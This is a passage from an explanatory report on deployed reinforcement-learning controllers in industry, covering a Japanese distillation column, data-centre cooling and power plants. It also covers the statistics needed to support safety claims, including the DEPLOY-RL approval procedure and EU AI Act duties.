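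$$e=\frac{\alpha_{in}}{\alpha_{out}},$$

where $\alpha_{in}$ is the heat flow per degree between the room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{out}$ the heat flow per degree between the room and the outdoors. In a simulated example, these were 90 and 45 watts per degree. Over five cold days, the controlled quarter of the building cost 18% less to heat, a saving of $1.83. The other three quarters cost $1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved 62 cents, or 1.5%. For a room with no outside wall, the apparent savings are entirely fictitious.

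### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best documented long run took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the column, and the plant's PID and model-based controllers couldn't correct for these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

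The automation company Yokogawa had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming) with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Two accounts describe how the companies applied it to the column. One is the announcement by Yokogawa (2022). The other is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article about a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. The work went through three stages:

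1. Engineers built a model of the column in OmegaLand, a plant simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary. They used the column's design information and, according to Sakura, actual plant data. FKDPP learned its policy in this simulator.
2. The team checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, they returned to training. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
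3. The policy then set the two valves itself.

The second stage tests the policy on real measurements at little risk. Running the policy on past data shows what it would have recommended, but not how the column would have responded. Live operation shows the response only to recommendations that an operator accepted, so the most unusual ones remain untested.

According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Several other layers of protection stayed active when the policy took control. Fixed rules limited the settings it could choose. The plant's control system raised alarms, and its interlocks blocked operations whose preconditions weren't met. Emergency shutdown and fire protection systems backed these up, and operators could switch the policy off at any time.

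The policy controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. An operator adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. All the product met its specification, but Yokogawa published no figures on how closely the policy held the liquid level. The announcement states that "basically, no human intervention was required", while Sakura reported no manual takeover at all. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

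The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. By then the controller had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control, but a footnote limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Van der Bijl (2023) repeats the figure without that limit in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, a conference abstract from Yokogawa's American subsidiary. Manual control was also a weaker baseline than the automatic rules in the Darmstadt heating trial.

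Yokogawa's own accounts differ on how well the policy worked after changes to the plant. Yokogawa reported that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But its customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new version with higher stability that began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Both accounts may be true, for example if they refer to different shutdowns or if the original version would also have worked. As published, they are weak evidence that a policy can keep working without retraining when its plant changes.

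By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems caused by the model. It works within 5% of the target level, and the plant's staff would like to narrow this to 2%.

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP policies now control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that these policies also learned in a simulator, and that engineers connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. In initial results, use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) fell by 10–15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The company has also made AI functions standard in a version of its control system that went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM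 R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

Yokogawa is also changing how it builds its simulators. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) shows a workflow that uses deep learning to generate the simulator from two years of plant records. This could save months of engineering, but records from a well-run plant contain little about how it behaves near its limits. A simulator built from design information can at least calculate what should happen there.

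### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

Google's data centres were an early large application of learned control. Su and colleagues describe a system developed by DeepMind that collects data from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the effects of different cooling actions, and the system picks the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. The local control system verifies the action before executing it.

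This arrangement checks each action twice, and the second check doesn't depend on the neural networks' predictions. If the networks wrongly predict that a server hall will stay cool with half its fans off, the local system can still reject the action. But it can reject only what its own rules identify as unsafe, so it could allow an unsafe combination of settings that are each permitted individually.

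DeepMind and Google later worked with the cooling company Trane on trials at two commercial facilities, described in 2022. The learned controllers saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. Su and colleagues attribute the safety of these trials to several measures that made the learning system take account of constraints. The learned system therefore helped keep operation within the limits, whereas the published safety case for Yokkaichi rests mainly on the layers around the policy.

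Other companies have reported larger savings, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute cut annual electricity use at small data centres by nearly 12%. Cooling uses about 40% of the energy at TELUS's sites, so if the 12% refers to total use and came entirely from cooling, electricity use for cooling fell by about 30%. In a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe, learned controllers trained in a digital twin reportedly reduced spending on heating, cooling and ventilation by 54%, although the building already used little energy. This figure needs more support than the others because it is so large and because it measures spending, so a fall in energy prices could explain part of it.

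A learned controller also has to save enough to cover the cost of installing it. *Building2Building* (2026) notes that the review of more than 100 field tests found inconsistent savings and little information on the cost of integrating the controllers. Each new building usually needs its own digital twin, and policies rarely transfer from one building to another. Training can start from the building's records instead, which avoids the cost of a twin. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, the learner first imitated the recorded operation of an occupied house in Indiana, without a simulator. It saved 20.9% of energy and took a third less effort to deploy than predictive control.

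### Power stations and grid control rooms

Some power stations have used learned controllers. DeepThermal, a system for adjusting combustion, learned only from operating records covering one to two years at coal-fired plants in China. It used data from more than 800 sensors to optimise about 100 control variables, and its developers deployed it at four plants. In tests at three load levels, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% within about an hour.

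Those tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours each and compared efficiency with its starting value, but other conditions, such as coal quality, may also have changed in that time. DeepThermal handles constraints with a Lagrangian method, so the boilers' ordinary protection systems must enforce any hard limits on pressure and temperature.

Su and colleagues describe four gas turbines at the Dubai utility DEWA, where a controller from Siemens Energy combines reinforcement learning with a digital twin. They list no real deployment in a grid control room. Even in simulation, the learned controllers in the RL2Grid benchmark did poorly on the larger grids.

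This gap has practical causes. Su and colleagues advise against using safe reinforcement learning for central grid dispatch, because it may occasionally break a constraint and model-based methods give firmer assurance. They also rule it out for protective relays, which must respond to every kind of fault within milliseconds. Regulators typically want strong theoretical guarantees, thorough validation and decisions that people can interpret, which current methods do not easily provide.

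A grid operator could still copy the second stage of the Yokkaichi project and let a policy recommend actions to the control room. This would suit planned switching, where an engineer has time to simulate the recommendation and reject it if necessary. It wouldn't work for emergency control, which can require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds.

### Who keeps the plant within its limits

The published accounts assign the task of enforcing safety limits differently:

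| Deployment | Learned controller sets | Described safeguards | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Two valves | Fixed rules, alarms, interlocks, shutdown systems, operators | 35 days, then more than four years of use |
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | Safety functions of the existing control system | Initial savings |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Constraints on the choice of action; check by the local control system | Description of the system in use |
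| Two commercial cooling sites | Cooling equipment | Constraint handling in the learning system | Savings of 9% and 13% |
| Four coal-fired plants | About 100 combustion variables | Limit on average cost during learning | Tests of up to 1.5 hours |

Layered protection makes a plant safer but makes it harder to judge the policy from the plant's accident record. Suppose a policy requests a dangerous valve setting once a month, and the other layers independently stop 99 out of 100 such requests. Over four years it makes 48 dangerous requests, yet the chance of no accident is 62%. A policy that never makes a dangerous request would most likely have no accidents either.

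Counts of interventions would help tell the two apart, as Malik's counts of filter overrides did for controllers in a simulated power grid. The accounts of the Yokkaichi column don't report how often the policy reached its fixed limits, set off an alarm or triggered an interlock. Industrial control systems routinely log such events, so ENEOS Materials could probably compile the counts.

The layers may also fail together. If the level sensor sticks, the policy, the fixed rules and the alarm could all rely on the same wrong reading unless the plant has a separate sensor for protection. The operators may also become a less reliable fallback. If they switch off the policy in Yokkaichi, they have to adjust the valves by hand again, and they may be out of practice after four years of automatic control.

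The companies have good reason to use learned controllers in this way. ENEOS kept its PID and model-based controllers where they worked, and chose a task that still needed constant manual adjustment. The alternative was to have a person, who could also make mistakes, make the same decision every 15 minutes, day and night. Van der Bijl cites expert estimates that more than 65% of industrial control loops perform poorly and up to 30% run in manual mode, so there may be many similar tasks.

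The existing alarms and interlocks protected the column against operators' mistakes, which is a reason to expect them to catch many of the policy's mistakes. However, the plant's staff say the policy moves both valves at once, which a person can't do, and sometimes in ways no operator would think of. It could therefore bring the column into conditions that the designers of those protections never considered. Engineers would need to check that the protections cover such conditions before relying on them.

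Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell or use the controllers, and they have little reason to announce abandoned pilots. The published successes therefore don't show what share of attempts succeed. The academic trial in Darmstadt is a useful exception, a published result in which the learned controller did worse than the old rules. ENEOS could have returned to manual control at any time, so its continued use of the controller is good evidence that the controller is useful to the plant, and stronger evidence than a favourable press release. But the decision to keep it also reflects the company's confidence in everything around it.

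## How much testing a safety claim needs

A controller that has run for weeks without a failure may be very safe or just lucky, but the length of the run puts an upper bound on its plausible failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of no failure in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

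$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

If a test records no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about three divided by the length of the test. The 35-day run in Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so if the policy had no failures in that time, the limit is about 0.0036 failures per hour, or one in 280 hours. A policy that never fails would produce the same record, as would about one in 20 policies that fail every 280 hours on average.

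Safety equipment has to be far more reliable than that. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related control and protection systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how many failure-free hours would support each level with 95% confidence, for a function that runs continuously:

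| Level | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Four years without a failure would still leave the bound almost nine times too high for the lowest level. A single failure would raise the time required for that level from 34 to 54 years.

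### Which hours count

Ladkin and Littlewood write that developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs generally can't do so. The method works only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones, the failure rate stays constant, someone detected every failure, and nothing unnoticed in the surroundings influenced the result. In one of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

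A learned controller can easily break these conditions. The Yokkaichi run took place in January and February, so it included no summer weather. Retraining a policy may change its failure rate, so the count of hours has to start again. Dangerous requests that an interlock blocked also count as failures of the policy.

If a program's behaviour depends on earlier inputs, everything between one reset and the next counts as a single trial. A recurrent policy that runs for five weeks without a reset has completed one trial, not 840 one-hour trials. At 95% confidence, one success shows only that the chance of failure per trial is below 95%.

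### Why simulated hours are not enough

A simulator that computes a day of operation in a hundredth of a second gets through 300,000 hours in about two minutes. But the plant's failure rate has two parts:

$$\lambda=\lambda_{modelled}+\lambda_{omitted}.$$

Simulated hours put a bound on only the first part, the failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose the burner valve on the hot-water tank sticks open once in 50,000 hours, and the policy then always lets the tank overheat. This alone causes $2\times10^{-5}$ failures per hour, twice the limit for level 1. A simulator without sticking valves would not reveal the problem however long it ran, and 840 hours on the plant would have less than a 2% chance of revealing it.

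An engineer who thinks of the sticking valve can test it efficiently by starting every simulator run with the valve stuck. If the policy handles 3,000 such runs without a failure, the rule of three puts its chance of failing in this situation below 0.1%. Multiplying by the valve's fault rate gives less than $2\times10^{-8}$ failures per hour from this cause.

That figure depends on the accuracy of the fault rate, which has to come from maintenance records, and of the simulator's model of what happens after the valve sticks. A tenfold error in the fault rate would matter little here. But if the simulated tank heats more slowly than the real one with the valve open, all 3,000 successes could be wrong. Logs of normal operation are little help in checking the simulated heating rate.

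### Approving a policy by simulation

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to put a trained policy into operation. The procedure can approve the policy, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

The operator first sets out a "deployment contract" that specifies a distribution of operating conditions, the highest acceptable probability of failure ($\varepsilon=5\%$), a limit on wrong approvals ($\alpha=10\%$) and a fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, with problems such as noisy sensors, delays or drift.

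Each simulated run receives a score,

$$f=1-\big(0.5\,v+0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}+0.2\,t_{rec}/H\big),$$

where $v$ is the violation rate, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, $t_{rec}$ is the time the plant needs to recover and $H$ is the length of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions in the contract. The procedure has four steps:

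1. **Search for the boundary.** A Gaussian process predicts the score under each condition $x$, with mean $\mu(x)$ and uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The program next simulates the condition with the highest value of $-|\mu(x)-0.8|+\beta\sigma(x)+\gamma w(x)$, where $w(x)$ is larger for conditions that are common in the contract, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. It therefore concentrates on likely conditions in which the policy might either pass or fail.
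2. **Predict the risk.** A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns the results of the search into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1.
3. **Measure the network's errors.** The program takes 500 further policies and tests each under new conditions drawn from the contract. The label $y$ is 1 if the policy turns out to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The error is $\max(0,\,y-\hat p)$, so only underestimates of risk count. The margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.
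4. **Decide.** The procedure approves the new policy if $\hat p+q\le0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$, and otherwise abstains.

The third step uses conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues applied to the errors of a learned plant model. Here each data point is a whole policy. If the new policy is comparable to the 500 policies, its error exceeds $q$ with a probability of at most 10%. A wrongly approved policy is unsafe but has $\hat p\le0.05-q$, so its error is at least $0.95+q$, which is more than $q$. The probability of wrongly approving the new policy is therefore also at most 10%.

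Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on a digital twin of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables. They compared it with 14 alternatives, including these:

| Method | Wrong approvals | Policies with a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, no approval procedure | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| Conventional PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
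| Robust predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Approval based on an ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Wrong approvals were rarer on the paper machine (3.7%) than on the chemical plant (5.1%). The search needed 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 320 for the ensemble. Removing the option to abstain increased wrong approvals the most, to 16.4%. Removing the emphasis on common conditions increased them to 8.2%.

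The fallback is not obviously safer than the policies it replaces. Jang and colleagues used robust predictive control as the fallback, and by their own measure it did worse than the policies DEPLOY-RL approved. But they tightened its limits by 15% in that role, which may have improved it.

### What an approval is worth

The definition of failure is lenient for a safety claim. If $v$ is the share of steps outside the limits, an eight-hour run of the paper machine could spend 96 minutes outside them and lose only 0.1 points, half the allowed loss. An approved policy may also fail in up to 5% of runs. If the contract matched real operation, this would be one failure per 160 hours, 625 times the maximum failure rate for safety integrity level 1. This could be acceptable for a paper machine, where a violation may mean paper of the wrong weight or moisture, but it would not be acceptable for a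 pressure limit.

The guarantee also limits unsafe approvals as a share of all policies submitted, not just the approved ones. If an operator submits 100 policies and the procedure approves 20, on average up to 10 of the 100 may be both unsafe and approved, so half of the approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The measured 4.4% is more reassuring because Jang and colleagues define it as a share of the approved policies.

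The margin can also change abruptly with the number of unsafe policies. Suppose 100 of the 500 policies are unsafe, each fails in 20% of conditions, and the network correctly predicts 0.2 for all of them. Each error is then 0.8, so $q$ is 0.8 and the procedure can never approve anything. If only 40 are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the procedure never abstains. The procedure works properly only if $\hat p$ is the probability that a policy is unsafe and is close to 1 for most unsafe policies.

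The proof requires the new policy and the 500 others to be exchangeable, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. The 500 came from 18 combinations of training settings, each repeated with about 28 random seeds. Policies with the same settings may behave alike, so the sample could contain much less information than 500 unrelated policies would. An engineer would also naturally submit the policy with the best simulated results, but Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection as a violation of their assumption.

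All the labels come from the simulator, and Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative". They suggest testing 500 policies in 500 eight-hour runs each, which would take 228 years on a real paper machine. They checked the digital twin against production records for the distribution of its measurements, their correlation over time and the response to sudden changes. These are sensible checks of ordinary behaviour, but they don't establish that the twin represents rare faults correctly.

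A wrong contract has a similar effect. When the actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30% they reached 19.4%, almost twice the promised limit, although regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues recommend recalibrating, validating the twin, and running the policy alongside the plant for a period without letting it take control. They rightly present DEPLOY-RL as one check on the way to operation.

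### Testing the protection instead

An independent protection layer greatly reduces the testing a plant needs. The rule of three also applies to functions that act on demand: 3,000 successful demands show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. Suppose the tank has a cut-off that closes the gas supply at 84 °C, with its own sensor and valve. If the policy makes no dangerous request in 840 hours and the cut-off passes 3,000 tests, the combined rate is at most

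$$0.0036\times0.001=3.6\times10^{-6}\ \text{per hour},$$

which is below the limit for level 1. Since each bound has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90%. Testing a simple cut-off 3,000 times might take a few weeks, compared with 34 years for the policy alone. The calculation assumes that the cut-off acts early enough, that the tests resemble real demands and that nothing disables both layers at once.

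IEC 61508 fits this arrangement because its levels apply to safety functions, not to the plant's entire control system. The standard has separate targets for functions that rarely have to act and for those that act often or continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that software carrying out a safety function must meet that function's level, and so must any other software that engineers can't clearly separate from it. If the cut-off were part of the same program as the neural-network policy, the network might have to meet the cut-off's level too.

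They also point out that the standard recommends methods for developing software but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves the failure rate its level implies. They know of very few cases where anyone has done this adequately. An engineer can therefore follow the recommended methods without having the failure-free hours in the table.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with learned components more directly. It offers guidance without prescribing a single method. It distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The tank's cut-off belongs to the second group.

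Developers who use AI inside a safety function need acceptance criteria for creating, validating and running the model. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a presentation about the report, lists questions they must settle, such as what counts as a correct output, which inputs to evaluate and when verification is complete. DEPLOY-RL's score, contract and decision rule are one possible set of answers, though its 5% failure limit is much too high for a safety function.

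### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical infrastructure. Such infrastructure includes heating, power, gas and water networks, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or automation, don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

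A policy that schedules burners to save gas would probably count as a safety component if nothing else limits the water temperature, because its failure could endanger people. If there is an independent cut-off, the operator has a good argument that the policy is not a safety component. Separate protection may therefore affect the policy's legal status as well as the amount of testing it needs.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, before the new definition became law. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and only operators that a government has designated as critical entities. It excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency.

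The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system, so the learned signal controllers in Sim2Signal would probably be high-risk too if a city used them. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The power grid examples are less clear. One system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions, but another that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not.

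Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, and keep technical documentation. They must also provide for automatic logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For a policy trained in simulation, the data requirement probably extends to the quality of the simulator. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so the provider must decide how many failure-free hours are enough. Technical standards could make this more precise, but they have been delayed, which is one reason the European Union gives for postponing these duties.

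For critical infrastructure, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products under EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. For machinery, including industrial robots, the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules instead, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator who retrains a policy after modifying the plant would have to check whether this counts as a significant change.
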